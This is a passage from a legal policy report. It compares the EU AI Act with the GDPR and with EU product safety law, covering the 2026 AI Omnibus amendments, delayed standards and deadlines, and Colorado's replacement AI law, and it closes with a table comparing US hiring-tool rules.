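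The legal effect of Article 4a is also unclear. Article 2(7) exempts it from the rule that the AI Act does not affect the GDPR, which suggests that Article 4a is itself an exception to Article 9 of the GDPR. But Article 4a applies its conditions "in addition to" the GDPR, which could mean that it only supplies the law that the public interest exception requires. A company would then still have to show that its particular test serves a substantial public interest.

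The company also needs an ordinary legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR. A company that sells a high-risk system can cite its legal obligation to look for bias. Organizations without that obligation, such as a hospital that uses the system, will probably have to rely on their "legitimate interests", which they must weigh against the interests of the people in the data. The seller may therefore find it easier than the hospital to justify the same test on the same data.

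The fourth condition may cause more trouble in practice. A hospital that finds a bias usually can't fix it, because the provider controls the model. The provider needs examples to correct the bias, but the hospital isn't allowed to pass the sensitive data to "other parties". The Act doesn't define that phrase. The GDPR's term, "third party", excludes processors, which are companies that handle data on someone else's instructions. If "other parties" includes processors, the hospital could not store the test data with a cloud service.

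### Human oversight and automated decisions

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, including by interpreting the output, overriding it and stopping the system. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. It allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent.

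Article 14 of the AI Act is about what a system lets a person do, while Article 22 of the GDPR is about how somebody reached a particular decision. A bank could buy scoring software with an excellent override function and still breach Article 22 if its loan officers approved every recommendation within four seconds. A customer's consent to a fully automated decision satisfies the GDPR, but the AI Act still requires the bank to assign somebody to oversee the software.

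The Court of Justice widened Article 22 in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. After a lender refused a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain its score. The agency revealed the score but kept the details of the calculation secret, and argued that the lender made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, there would be a gap in legal protection, because the lender could not explain a calculation it had never seen and the agency would have no duty to explain it.

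After this judgment, leaving the final decision to a loan officer may not keep a credit score outside Article 22. If the officer nearly always follows the score, the agency has itself made an Article 22 decision and needs one of the three exceptions. Under the AI Act, an agency that runs its own scoring software is both provider and deployer, so its overseer works at the agency and probably never sees the loan application. The agency could therefore meet the AI Act's oversight duties and still breach the GDPR with every score it sells.

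This is a divergence as this report uses the term. The AI Act permits high-risk systems under certain conditions, but it does not entitle anyone to use them. According to Recital 63, classifying a system as high-risk does not make its use lawful under other EU law. A lender can satisfy both articles by having a competent person examine each significant decision and treating the score as one piece of evidence among several. This costs money, and it may defeat the purpose of scoring for a lender with a million small loans.

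Article 22 also applies to systems that the AI Act hardly regulates. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), which cover the EU's law on online platforms, point out that showing a user particular content through a recommender system could count as a "decision" if the consequences are serious. Most recommender systems are not high-risk under the AI Act, so Article 14 does not apply to them.

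### Two impact assessments

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. Article 27 of the AI Act requires certain deployers of high-risk systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use one. Those deployers are mainly public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and businesses that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance.

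A bank introducing a new credit scoring system would have to prepare both a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR and a fundamental rights impact assessment under the AI Act. Each describes the system, the people it affects, the risks to them and the bank's measures against those risks. The GDPR assessment also examines whether the bank needs the data, and the AI Act assessment covers how people will oversee the system. The bank must send the outcome of the AI Act assessment to the market surveillance authority, which enforces product rules. It must consult the data protection authority only if high risks would remain despite its measures.

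The overlap between the two laws' assessments is the plainest in the five comparisons. *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework* (Graux, Garstka and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Parliament's industry committee, criticises it for creating "duplication and uncertainty". The AI Act's drafters anticipated some of this, so if a data protection assessment already covers some of the required points, the AI Act assessment only has to complement it.

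Gintarė Pažereckaitė, a legal officer at the EDPB, said at the IAPP conference that a deployer who needs the AI Act assessment will most likely need the GDPR one too, though the reverse isn't necessarily true. Roccia reports that the EDPB may let operators cover both in one document. That would save most of the paperwork, but two authorities would still be involved and could disagree about the same system. If only one of them objected to a bank's system, the bank could satisfy both by respecting the objection, so the laws would still not contradict each other.

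### Keeping logs and erasing data

The AI Act and the GDPR appear to conflict over records, much like the rules facing the clinic that must both delete a scan and keep it. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically while they run, and providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The log of a program that scores CVs might show each applicant's result and when the program produced it, which is personal data. The GDPR forbids anyone to keep personal data longer than necessary and lets people demand its erasure. IAPP warns that the logs may complicate people's rights to see, correct and erase their data.

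The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless EU or national law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise. The GDPR's right to erasure does not apply where EU or national law obliges the organisation to process the data. Read strictly, these exceptions are circular, because a provider must keep the log unless the GDPR requires erasure, and the GDPR requires erasure unless the provider must keep the log.

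The GDPR sets no fixed period for logs. It allows a company to keep them for as long as the purpose requires, and complying with a legal duty is a legitimate purpose. The company can therefore refuse to erase the log during the six months, but it must be able to justify keeping it longer. The pair is a divergence, since one retention period can satisfy both laws. The exception in the AI Act still matters if a more specific rule, such as a national limit on employee records, sets a shorter period.

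The risk for companies is keeping too much. A cautious compliance department may take "at least six months" as a reason to keep everything for years, and authorities penalise keeping data too long. Europrivacy reports that the Italian authority fined the airline Emirates €180,000 in May 2026, partly because it kept passengers' medical forms for seven years.

The AI Act also requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. This rarely conflicts with erasure, since the documents describe the data rather than contain them. The two laws also require different kinds of records, and neither could replace the other. The GDPR's record of processing is a register with entries such as "applicants' CVs, for recruitment, six months", whereas an AI Act log might show that the program gave applicant 3117 a score of 0.61 at 10:42. It therefore seems too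 strong to call the logging duties redundant, as Graux and colleagues do, or to describe them as mirroring each other, as IAPP does.

Personal data is much harder to erase once a provider has trained a model on it. People's details may remain in the model's parameters, where nobody can find and delete them like a row in a table. Graux and colleagues find it unclear how companies should then handle requests for access, correction or erasure. The AI Act has no rule for such requests and leaves them to the GDPR, which covers them on paper. In practice there is a gap, because the GDPR's right to erasure suits records that somebody can find.

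### Provider and deployer, controller and processor

Each law assigns its duties to its own set of roles. Under the AI Act the role depends on who made or branded a system and who uses it. Under the GDPR the controller decides why and how to process personal data, and the processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The same two companies can therefore stand in several combinations, even when they deal in the same CV software:

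| Situation | AI Act | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor hosts the software; employer uploads applications | Vendor is provider, employer is deployer | Vendor is processor, employer is controller |
| Vendor also trains its next version on the applications | No change | Vendor becomes a controller for the training |
| Employer runs the software on its own computers; vendor never sees an application | No change | Employer is controller; vendor has no role |
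| Employer sells the software on under its own name | Employer becomes provider | No change |

The mismatch is a divergence of definitions, and it does little harm as long as each company knows its role under both laws. A contract between the two companies can resolve most of it. Graux and colleagues recommend amendments to clarify the roles, since small firms find chains of responsibility hard to follow.

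The mismatch matters more when the task is to find bias in a system already in use. The vendor must deal with bias and monitor its system after selling it, but the applications are part of the employer's operation. If the vendor is a processor, it may use them only as the employer instructs. If it decides on its own to test them for bias, it becomes a controller and needs its own legal basis. If the employer holds the ethnicity data, the fourth condition of Article 4a bars the employer from passing them to the vendor. The employer may run the test itself, but Article 4a doesn't require it to. A bias that appears only among one customer's applicants can therefore remain undetected even though everybody has complied. This gap is the most serious of these misfits for the applicants, because the GDPR protects their data while nobody checks whether the program treats them fairly.

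### How two studies classify the problems

Graux and colleagues list three GDPR problems in their summary: duplicated impact assessments, redundant transparency and logging duties, and unclear rights over data inside models. None is a contradiction, since the first two are overlaps and the third is close to a gap. The study concludes that the duties are mostly reasonable one by one, but that applying them to the same company at once often makes them "duplicative, inconsistent or unclear". It adds that this may hurt European start-ups more than large foreign firms that can absorb the cost.

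The parliamentary committee had asked what the rules mean for a competitive AI industry, so the study started from burdens on companies. This made it more likely to find duplicated forms than a missing duty to test for bias, since a missing duty burdens no company. The summary also doesn't quantify the burden of the overlaps, such as how long the double assessment takes a bank.

*The AI Act between Digital and Sectoral Regulations*, a late 2024 study by Philipp Hacker for the Bertelsmann Foundation, also finds overlapping and inconsistent duties. The studies differ mainly in scope. Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, compares the AI Act with the GDPR, platform law and the rules for finance, medical devices and cars. Graux and colleagues concentrate on digital laws and the general framework for product safety.

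Graux and colleagues want the EU to consolidate its digital laws in the long term and, until then, want authorities to recognise each other's assessments. A combined assessment would help the bank with its two data and AI documents, but banking supervisors would still have their own requirements for the same credit model. Anyone who accepts Hacker's wider view of the problem will therefore expect less from a reform confined to digital law.

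### The case that the laws complement each other

Data protection authorities tend to describe the relationship more favourably, and they have good arguments. The AI Act borrows its definitions of personal data, special categories and profiling from the GDPR, so companies do not face competing definitions. The laws also apply at different stages. The AI Act regulates a system's design before anyone uses it on an applicant, and the GDPR protects applicants whose data the system processes. A controller that buys software often cannot assess its risks because the vendor won't explain how it works. The AI Act obliges providers of high-risk systems to supply instructions and information, and deployers must use that information in their GDPR assessments.

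The transparency duties in the two laws overlap only in part. Pažereckaitė argued that meeting the AI Act's transparency duties can help a company fulfill some of its accountability duties under the GDPR. Geering pointed out, however, that GDPR transparency exists so that people can exercise their rights, while transparency about AI can build trust in a technology. An employer that tells applicants "we use AI to sort CVs" may satisfy the AI Act, but an applicant who wants to contest a rejection needs to know what the program did with the CV.

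The view that the two laws complement each other is largely compatible with the criticism, since laws with compatible aims can still make a company do the same work twice. The two sides disagree over who should bear the remaining burden. The complementary view holds up well for transparency, oversight and impact assessments, because a company that does more satisfies both laws. It is weaker for bias testing, where doing more to prevent discrimination means using more of the data that the GDPR protects most strictly. Extra effort cannot remove that trade-off, and Article 4a is a political choice about how to balance the two aims.

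### The joint guidelines

Many of these questions need an authoritative interpretation rather than a new law, and the Commission and the EDPB have promised one. In December 2024 the EDPB called for clarity on how the GDPR and the AI Act interact. In October 2025 the EDPB's *109th Plenary meeting* announced that the board was working with the Commission's AI Office on joint guidelines.

The expected date of the guidelines has moved several times. *AI developers, users to see guidelines on EU AI Act interplay* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission planned its guidance on the AI Act and other EU laws for around the third quarter of 2026. A month later, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, forecast an earlier date in *Guidelines on EU AI Act and GDPR interplay ready early next year* (Bertuzzi and Brandstätter, 2025). In March 2026, an EU official said that the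 guidelines would not wait for the amendments to the AI Act and that a draft would appear in the coming months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won’t wait for amendments*). In June, Roccia still expected a first draft soon and thought the final version possible by the end of the year.

The amendments came in July, before the guidelines, which still had no public draft at the start of December 2026. Even a prompt draft would take time to become final, judging by the guidelines on platform law, which the EDPB adopted for consultation in September 2025 and in final form a year later.

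According to Pažereckaitė, the joint guidelines will cover transparency, risk assessments, bias detection and accountability, with concrete examples. They could clarify whether one document can serve as both assessments, what "other parties" means, and whether a company needs anything besides Article 4a to test for bias. But guidelines only interpret the law, and they do not bind the Court of Justice or national courts. Because the Act does not require deployers to test for bias, the guidelines cannot require it either.

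The GDPR itself may also change before they are final, because a second proposal, the Digital Omnibus, would amend it directly. *AI Act and GDPR Interplay*, a set of slides from the IAPP conference, describes one planned exemption that would let AI providers process "residual" special category data under specific conditions while developing and operating AI. Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, for the German news site netzpolitik.org, that on October 21, 2026 the member states agreed a negotiating position that would open personal data to AI training. The proposal was still in the legislative process in early December, according to Pliauškaitė's *Notes from the IAPP Europe*. If it passes with that exemption, special category data that a provider did not deliberately collect would fall under one set of conditions and data it uses for bias tests under another, so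 the provider would have to know which it was handling.

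## The EU AI Act, product safety law and the moving deadlines

The AI Act's drafters tried to leave the GDPR as it was, but they built on product safety law. The EU already had laws for machinery, medical devices, toys, lifts and many other goods, and most of these laws work in the same way. The manufacturer has to meet the law's safety requirements and show that the product complies through a "conformity assessment". For riskier goods, the assessment involves a notified body, an independent testing organisation that a national authority has approved.

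Annex I of the AI Act lists these laws in two groups. For products under the laws in Section A, the AI Act applies alongside the product's own law. For products under the laws in Section B, which originally covered transport (cars, trains, ships' equipment, aircraft), very little of the AI Act applies directly, and the EU has to write the Act's requirements into the sector's own rules. In both groups, Article 6(1) makes AI high-risk if the product needs a third-party assessment and the AI is either a safety component of the product or the product itself.

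### One robot under two laws

A warehouse might use a robot arm to stack boxes. A camera and a neural network monitor the floor around the arm and stop it when somebody comes too close.

As a machine, the robot falls under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to a legislative update by AREA (2026), a trade body for refrigeration contractors. Manufacturers assess most machines themselves, as the farm machinery association CEMA explains in *The new Machinery Regulation is published*. But the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*, lists six categories that need third-party assessment. Two involve machine learning: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and machines with such systems built in. If the robot's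 person detector falls into one of these categories, a notified body has to examine it.

Machinery was in Section A until July 2026, so the AI Act would also have applied to the detector from 2 August 2027. Article 43(3) includes the AI Act's requirements in the product law's assessment, so the manufacturer would have had to meet both sets of requirements in one procedure. Machinery law requires an analysis of how the arm could injure a worker, and the AI Act requires a risk management system that covers, among other things, the detector failing to detect one. Both require technical documentation and records, but the Machinery Regulation requires data on safety-related decisions to be kept for a year, while the AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months.

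The documentation requirements overlap, while the log periods diverge. The AI Act already let manufacturers merge its risk and quality management into their existing systems. It also covers matters that machinery law hardly touches, such as the quality of training data. How much duplication remained is hard to judge, and the legislators' own recitals to the 2026 amendment are inconsistent. One states that the AI Act complements the product laws "without duplicating them". Five recitals later, another warns that applying it together with the Machinery Regulation "might lead to overlaps".

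### Shared terms with different tests

Both laws use the term "safety component", but they define it differently. Under the Machinery Regulation, a component qualifies only if it is sold separately, it has a safety function, its failure endangers people, and the machine could run without it or with an ordinary part in its place. Under the AI Act, a component qualifies if it has a safety function or if its failure endangers people or property. A detector that the robot's maker builds into the robot and doesn't sell separately is therefore a safety component under the AI Act but not under the Machinery Regulation, which treats it as part of the machine.

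The Commission's 2021 draft, which EU Monitor reproduces in *Legal provisions of COM(2021)202*, borrowed the AI Act's definition of an AI system, but the final list of high-risk machinery uses the narrower-sounding phrase "self-evolving". It's unclear whether a neural network that the maker trains once and then freezes counts as self-evolving. If it doesn't, the robot may need no third-party assessment, in which case its detector isn't high-risk under Article 6(1), although a failure would be just as dangerous.

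"Substantial modification" matters because it can trigger a new assessment. Suppose the warehouse owner retrains the detector on its own video, and the detector becomes worse at spotting people who are crouching. Under the AI Act, this is a substantial modification if the original assessment did not foresee the change and the change affects compliance, for example with the accuracy requirement. Under the Machinery Regulation, the change must create a hazard or increase a risk in a way that calls for certain new protective measures, such as guards that require changes to the safety controls. Retraining might not meet that test, but fitting a longer arm that needs such guards would, even if the detector stayed the same. The 2021 draft of the Machinery Regulation tied the definition to loss of compliance, much as the AI Act does, so the two tests were nearly the same at first.

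Makers of medical devices have the same problem. The European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025) is official guidance on how device law and the AI Act apply together. OpenRegulatory, a website for device makers, explains in a commentary of the same name that one notified-body assessment covers both laws, but that the manufacturer must check each later change against each law separately. Changes to a learning system do not count as substantial under the AI Act if the manufacturer specified them in advance and the first assessment covered them.

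### What the AI Omnibus changed for products

The AI Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so the robot's maker now has to follow one law instead of two. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) that Parliament had wanted to move every product law in Section A, but that the final text moved only machinery.

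After the move, the Commission must add the AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under a power in the law. These must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reporting, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, the robot's maker has to meet the Machinery Regulation's safety requirements in full, as the French occupational safety body EUROGIP points out in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, but not the AI Act's. This interval could last 18 months from January 2027, compared with about six under the old dates.

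The Omnibus also has an interim rule for manufacturers that counts AI meeting the AI Act's technical standards as meeting the Machinery Regulation's requirements for high-risk AI. But the Commission has yet to write those requirements, and most of the standards don't exist.

Medical devices, toys and lifts stayed in Section A. So a robot that stacks boxes will get its AI rules from machinery law, while one that positions patients for radiotherapy gets them from the AI Act. For Section A products, the Commission must publish guidelines on combining the laws by 1 August 2027. By 2 August 2027, it must also specify which AI Act duties it will limit because the product's own law protects people at least as well.

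Aviation was in Section B from the start. The original AI Act told the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when writing certain aviation rules, but it added that instruction to only some of the relevant articles of the aviation regulation. The Omnibus adds it to seven more, covering areas such as air operations, aerodromes and air traffic controllers. This closes a gap that anyone could have found by listing the Commission's rule-making powers and checking each one for the instruction. The aviation wording is still weaker than the machinery wording, because the Commission has to take the requirements "into account" rather than reflect them, and it has no deadline.

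The Omnibus also added Article 4a on bias tests, softened the duty to train staff in AI, and extended some relief for small firms to somewhat larger ones. It gave the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for supervising certain systems, such as those built by the developer of the underlying general-purpose model. Under certain conditions, products that meet the EU's cybersecurity law for digital goods now count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement. A bank may now copy relevant parts of its data protection assessment into its fundamental rights assessment.

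### Duties that would have arrived before the standards

The AI Act states its requirements in general terms, such as that a high-risk system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request, are supposed to supply the detail. Companies don't have to follow these standards, but those that do get a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities initially assume they comply.

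The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was final, and wanted them by April 2025. According to a research note for members of the European Parliament, CEN and CENELEC missed that date and then a revised one of August 2025. Slides from the Council of the European Union give the revised date as August 2026, but the full set was not ready by then either. The same slides show the high-risk duties starting in August 2026 and the standards projected to arrive in the third or fourth quarter. *What happened*, a post on Adam Leon Smith's blog, attributes the delays to the complexity of the task, the need for consensus in an unusually large committee, and requirements that no existing international standard covered.

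In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed to skip the final vote on a standard if its public consultation went well, on terms set out in *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Companies get the standard sooner, but because comments from the consultation are left for the next version, they may have to adapt to a revision soon afterwards. The first standard, on quality management, came out on 30 July 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). A standard gives the presumption of conformity only once the Commission has reviewed it and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, which in this case took until October. The other standards were still in development then.

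The missing standards would also force some manufacturers to use a notified body. Certain product laws let a manufacturer skip the notified body if it has applied harmonised standards. Under Article 43(3), the maker of a product with high-risk AI may do this only if it has also applied standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system itself. The quality management standard doesn't meet this condition because it covers the company's procedures. If the duties applied today, a manufacturer that normally assesses its own toys would have to pay a notified body for any toy with a high-risk AI system.

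### The deadline of 2 August 2026

| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Original list of banned practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market by August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
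| High-risk systems in areas such as hiring, credit and policing (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025, and negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026 (Fazlioglu, *Rewriting the rules of AI*, 2026). Parliament voted in June, Parliament and the Council signed the text on 8 July, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. EU regulations normally enter into force on the twentieth day after publication, which would have been 13 August. The legislators shortened the wait to three days, so the law took effect on 27 July, six days before the 2 August deadline.

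If they had missed it, the high-risk duties for Annex III systems would have applied on 2 August as originally planned. A company launching new CV-sorting software on 3 August would have had to comply without any cited standards and, in some countries, without a working authority to ask. Systems already on the market would have been exempt until somebody significantly changed their design. The warehouse robot would not have been affected for another year. If the Omnibus had then arrived in mid-August, it would have suspended duties that had already applied for a couple of weeks, leaving it unclear which duties companies had to meet for that period.

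### New seams

The Omnibus gave the AI Act more start dates, some of them within a single article. Most of Article 5, the list of banned practices, has applied since February 2025, but two of its points have applied only since 2 December 2026. A person or program reading the article in between would have found bans that were in force but did not yet apply. Lawyers get these dates wrong too. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, correctly gives the end of the grace period for marking AI-generated content as 2 December 2026 in its text, but gives it as 2 December 2027 in a table.

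The Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, on high-risk systems, which contain the classification rules and the main duties. It did not postpone the sections on notified bodies and conformity assessment, which have applied since August 2025 and August 2026 respectively. The procedure for assessing high-risk systems therefore already applies, but the requirements they must be assessed against do not. This probably does no harm, because the rule that makes a system high-risk has also been postponed.

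The exemption for existing systems in Article 111(2) covers those marketed before "the date of application of Chapter III", but Chapter III now has more than one such date. Cuatrecasas sensibly reads this as the date for the relevant type of system. The exemption ends when a system's design undergoes "significant changes", which is a different phrase from "substantial modification". A maker of medical software may therefore have to check one update against three tests: significant change under device law, substantial modification under the AI Act, and significant design change under the exemption.

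The new definition of a safety component also leaves some cases unclear. DLA Piper contrasts AI that optimises a factory's energy use, which is not a safety component if its failure only wastes energy, with AI that detects overheating and shuts the equipment down, which is. An optimiser whose failure could burn down a warehouse full of stock with nobody inside is harder to classify. Article 3 counts danger to property, but Article 6 excludes systems used solely for optimisation unless their failure would endanger "health and safety", and that exception does not mention property.

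### For and against amending the law before it applied

Colorado has also postponed an AI law before it took effect, and there are good practical reasons for such delays. A company that complies before standards exist must work out its own interpretation and may have to redo the work when the standards arrive. Authorities in different countries would also have interpreted the requirements differently, which was one reason the European Union gave for its delay. Changing the structure early is also cheaper, because if machinery had moved to Section B in 2029, manufacturers would have held certificates under an arrangement that no longer existed.

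One argument against the delay is that the standards are voluntary. The requirements had been public since July 2024, and a company could have met them without a presumption of conformity. This argument is strongest for most Annex III systems, because providers of CV-sorting or credit-scoring software assess their own products whether or not standards exist. Only biometric systems on that list may need a notified body. The missing standards hurt manufacturers of regulated products more, yet those manufacturers got twelve extra months while providers of CV-sorting software got sixteen.

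The delay also does harm beyond the lost months. A hiring program that goes on sale in November 2027 stays exempt, as do later copies of the same model, for as long as its maker leaves the design unchanged. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030. Companies that prepared for August 2026 spent money that their slower competitors saved, and may be less inclined to prepare on time again. The legislators also narrowed the meaning of "safety component" before any authority had applied the old definition to a product, so they had to guess which products it would wrongly cover.

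I think the change is right on balance for machinery, because the AI requirements will return through machinery law if the Commission writes them on time. The delay for hiring and credit software is harder to justify on the merits, though by July 2026 the alternative was to let the duties start within days in countries that weren't ready to enforce them.

The Commission had instead proposed that the duties start six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available. Companies would not have had to comply before those tools existed, but they would have been unable to plan, and the Commission would have controlled when the law began. Parliament and the Council both insisted on fixed dates. If the remaining standards are late again, the duties will take effect without them in December 2027, as they would have in August 2026.

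## AI laws in the US states

Colorado was the first US state to pass a general law on AI in important decisions. Like the European Union, Colorado postponed its law before it applied, but then replaced most of it. Meanwhile, other states and cities passed narrower laws, and a company that hires across the country has to follow all of them.

### Colorado's first law

Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed *Senate Bill 24-205* on May 17, 2024. It covered any AI system that made, or was a "substantial factor" in making, a "consequential decision" about a person's job, loan, housing, insurance, education or health care, among other things. The law required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", which it defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact resulting from the use of AI.

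Deployers also had to run a risk management programme and complete an impact assessment every year and within ninety days of any substantial modification. They had to tell people about the system before the decision. Anyone who then received an unfavourable decision was entitled to the main reasons for it, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal. If a company did all this, a court would presume that it had taken reasonable care.

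Polis signed the act "with reservations". According to DLA Piper (2024), he objected that it regulated the results of using AI "regardless of intent", whereas discrimination law usually prohibits discriminatory conduct. The objection was only partly fair, because US employment law has long treated some practices as unlawful for their effects alone, and the Colorado definition covered only differences that were already unlawful. Pluribus News' *Colorado blazes trail with AI regulation bill* reports that his letter also called for federal rules to avoid a patchwork of state laws. The letter asked legislators to improve the act before it took effect in February 2026.

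Colorado legislators tried twice in 2025 to amend the state's AI act. According to The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026), Senator Robert Rodriguez, the act's sponsor, withdrew his own amendments because few participants in his task force backed them. Two rival bills then failed in a special session that August, mainly over how developers and deployers should share liability. The legislature only moved the act's start date to June 30, 2026. According to the fiscal note in Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-004* (2025), the bill that did so kept its original title, "Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems", which does not mention the delay.

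### The working group and the replacement

In October 2025 Polis convened a working group, which met in private. Companies and trade associations in the group often disagreed with unions and civil rights advocates. On March 17, 2026 he announced that the group had unanimously agreed on a new framework. State Representative Brianna Titone, another sponsor of the 2024 act, was more cautious in StateScoop's *Colorado releases new AI Policy framework aimed revising the state’s 2024 law*. She said that no legislators had taken part, "by design because of open meeting laws", and that she understood many members had voted yes with caveats.

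The framework replaced the duty of care with notices and individual rights. It let people ask for human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", because some companies and schools had feared that unlimited appeals would occupy most of their staff. It settled the liability dispute by dividing fault between developer and deployer according to each one's part in the violation.

After five months of private negotiation, the public stage took two weeks. Senators introduced the bill on May 1, the Senate passed it 34–1 and the House 57–6, and Polis signed it on May 14, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The act gives companies 60 days to fix a violation, rather than the framework's 90. It also regulates contracts between developers and deployers, which the framework did not, by voiding clauses that make one party cover the other's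 liability for the other's own discrimination.

### What changed

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) regulates automated decision-making technology (ADMT) used to "materially influence" a consequential decision. An output materially influences a decision if it is a "non-de minimis factor" (more than a trivial one) and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people.

Two law firms disagree about the new law's scope. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) calls it significantly narrower. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) says the threshold may be lower, since "non-de minimis" sounds like less than "substantial". But the new law looks narrower in one respect, because the 2024 act defined "substantial factor" loosely, as one that assists in the decision and is *capable*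 of altering the outcome. If a loan officer sees an AI credit score but refuses the loan because of an unpaid tax bill, and would have refused it whatever the score, the old test covers the decision because a credit score is capable of altering it. The new test arguably doesn't, because the score had no effect.

Goodwin is right that the scope widened in other ways. ADMT includes simple statistical scoring that few people would call AI, and the new act protects people outside Colorado who apply for opportunities there. The 2024 act covered lending and health care decisions but exempted many banks and many of those who make health care decisions. Goodwin calls these exemptions "contradictions", but they were closer to gaps, because the state deferred to federal laws that did not necessarily impose similar duties. The new act removes the exemption for banks and keeps most of the one for health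 care, but not for hiring decisions.

The replacement no longer requires impact assessments, risk management programmes or reports of discrimination to the Attorney General. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, calls these important safety and testing requirements in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Goodwin expects many companies to keep testing, because they can no longer use contracts to shift liability for discrimination and will want evidence that they took care. That may be true of large companies with lawyers, but a small employer that buys a cheap screening tool has little reason to test it until somebody sues.

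Both laws set a three-year retention period, but for different records and from different dates. Under the 2024 act, a deployer had to keep its impact assessments for three years after it last used the system. Under the new law, it must keep records that show compliance for three years after each decision.

### Seams between the two acts

The new act takes effect and repeals the old one on January 1, 2027. It does not postpone the 2024 duties, which were due to start on June 30, 2026, so read literally, it left them in force for the second half of 2026. Goodwin and EPIC both treat the replacement as a further delay, which is surely what legislators meant. The difference had no practical effect, because a federal court order in a lawsuit by the AI company xAI had barred the Attorney General from enforcing either version.

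The act also seems to contain a numbering mistake. It brings a few provisions into force immediately so that the Attorney General can write rules before January 2027. One of them is section 6-1-1706(6), which covers adding parties to a lawsuit and did not need to take effect early. The general power to make rules, including rules on the meaning of "materially influence", is in the previous subsection, 1706(5). Read literally, the act gives the Attorney General that power only on January 1, 2027.

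The Colorado Department of Law (2026) published draft rules in August anyway, citing both 1706(5) and the rule-making section of the 2024 act, 1707. If the old act remained law until January, the old section may supply the missing power. But from January 1 the new act uses the number 1707 for liability, so a person or program checking the rules' legal basis against the 2027 code would find a section unrelated to rule-making.

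Colorado's draft rules offer two possible standards for when an output is more than a minimal factor and when to presume material influence, according to Law Week Colorado's *Colorado AG issues notice of public hearing on AI, chatbots*. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a public hearing for October 26. The Attorney General must adopt final rules on explanations and human review by January 1, days before he leaves office because of term limits.

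The act handles some older laws more carefully. A lender that sends a notice under federal credit law does not need to send a second one, as long as the federal notice also contains everything Colorado requires. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the act does not address the Colorado Privacy Act's rules on profiling, which let people opt out of some automated decisions. A landlord who screens tenants with software may therefore have to follow both sets of rules. The Privacy Act rules let the landlord refuse an opt-out if a person was sufficiently involved in the decision, but the tenant could still ask for human review under the new act. The Privacy Act mostly excludes job applicants, so this problem rarely arises in hiring.

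### One hiring tool under five laws

Suppose a company with offices in Denver, Los Angeles, New York and Chicago advertises a job that the new employee can do from any of them. A thousand people apply. Software trained on past applications ranks the new ones, and a recruiter reads the top fifty, leaving the other 950 unread.

| Law | Test for the tool | Does this tool meet it? | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
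| Colorado SB 26-189, from January 2027 | Output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking | Yes | Notice before use; explanation within 30 days of a rejection; correction and human review on request; records for three years |
| California privacy agency's ADMT rules, duties from January 2027 | Technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Yes for the 950, probably not for the fifty | Notice before use; opt-out, with exceptions; explanation on request; risk assessment |
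| California civil rights rules, since October 2025 | Computational process that makes an employment decision or helps a person make one | Yes | No discriminatory use; records for four years |
| New York City Local Law 144, with enforcement since July 2023 | Score, ranking or similar output that counts more than any other criterion, or is the only one | Yes, at the cut after fifty | Independent bias audit within the past year; public summary; notice ten business days ahead |
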